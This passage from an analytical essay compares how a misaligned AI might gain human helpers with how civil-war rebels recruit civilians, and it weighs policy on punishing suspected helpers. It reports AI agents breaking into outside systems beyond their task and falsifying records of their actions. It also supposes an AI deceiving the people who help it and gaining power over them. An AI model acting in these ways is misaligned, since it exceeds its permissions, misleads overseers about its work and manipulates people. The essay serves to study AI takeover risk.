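A government that feared human helpers would face a version of the identification problem, because a person working for an AI might look like someone fond of a chatbot. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people are strongly attached to AI systems and 100 of them are helping a misaligned one. A test that caught 90 percent of the helpers and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others would flag 90 helpers and about 10,000 innocent people. Punishing everyone who campaigned for AI welfare would be even less accurate.

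Whether punishing people by mistake would push bystanders towards the AI depends on their motive. The security account predicts that it would only if the AI could protect them. Early on it probably couldn't, so frightened people would do better to keep quiet, cut their ties or, like many Guatemalans, side with the government they feared. Outrage could move people even without that protection. The friends and families of those punished would have a new reason to oppose the authorities, and a few might look for a way to act on it.

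The GPT-4o campaign is a very mild precedent. In Wu's study, 13 percent of the posts that made demands objected to people portraying the model's users as addicted or deluded, slightly more than the share that raised rights and welfare. This ridicule was milder than punishment, but it gave the campaigners a complaint that had little to do with the model.

The safer policy would be to punish people for what they have done and leave them a way to prove their innocence. Helpers who changed their minds would also need a safe way to come forward, which rebel deserters in Sierra Leone often lacked.

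### Reasons to doubt the comparison

All this assumes that a misaligned AI would need people who knew what they were helping, and it might not. Suleyman describes an incident in 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents, told only to maximise their score on a test, worked together to break into outside computer systems and falsified records of what they had done. He mentions no human accomplice. The agents were pursuing a test score rather than power over people, but one another's help was enough. With hundreds of millions of copies, as in Karnofsky's scenario, a misaligned AI might need human allies only at the beginning, if at all.

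An AI that did need people could also deceive them, and then their motives for joining it would hardly matter. Civil wars offer few parallels. Rebels may lie about their aims, but a villager who gives them rice usually knows that he is feeding rebels. Someone who helps an AI might think he is doing an ordinary job or talking to a human. Honest information would protect him better than changing his motives would.

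An AI might also differ from an armed group in its relationship with its helpers. Guerrillas depend on neighbours who know who they are. An AI would need computers and electricity, which people now control, but the technicians who supplied them might not know they were sustaining it. It could not offer the comradeship of shared danger, which helps keep fighters in an armed group. If AI systems fought on both sides, people would be choosing between two alliances of humans and machines, probably according to their existing loyalties to a country or community.

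People might end up on a misaligned AI's side without ever choosing it. *Would more dangerous AI be safer* argues that as AI systems become more capable, people will give them more responsibility because they seem friendly and trustworthy, and will see less need to check their work. Nobody in that account takes a risk or joins anything. The Nicaraguan peasant who drifted into the contras knew by the end which side he was on, but people who gradually delegated their decisions to a misaligned AI might never realize they were on its side.
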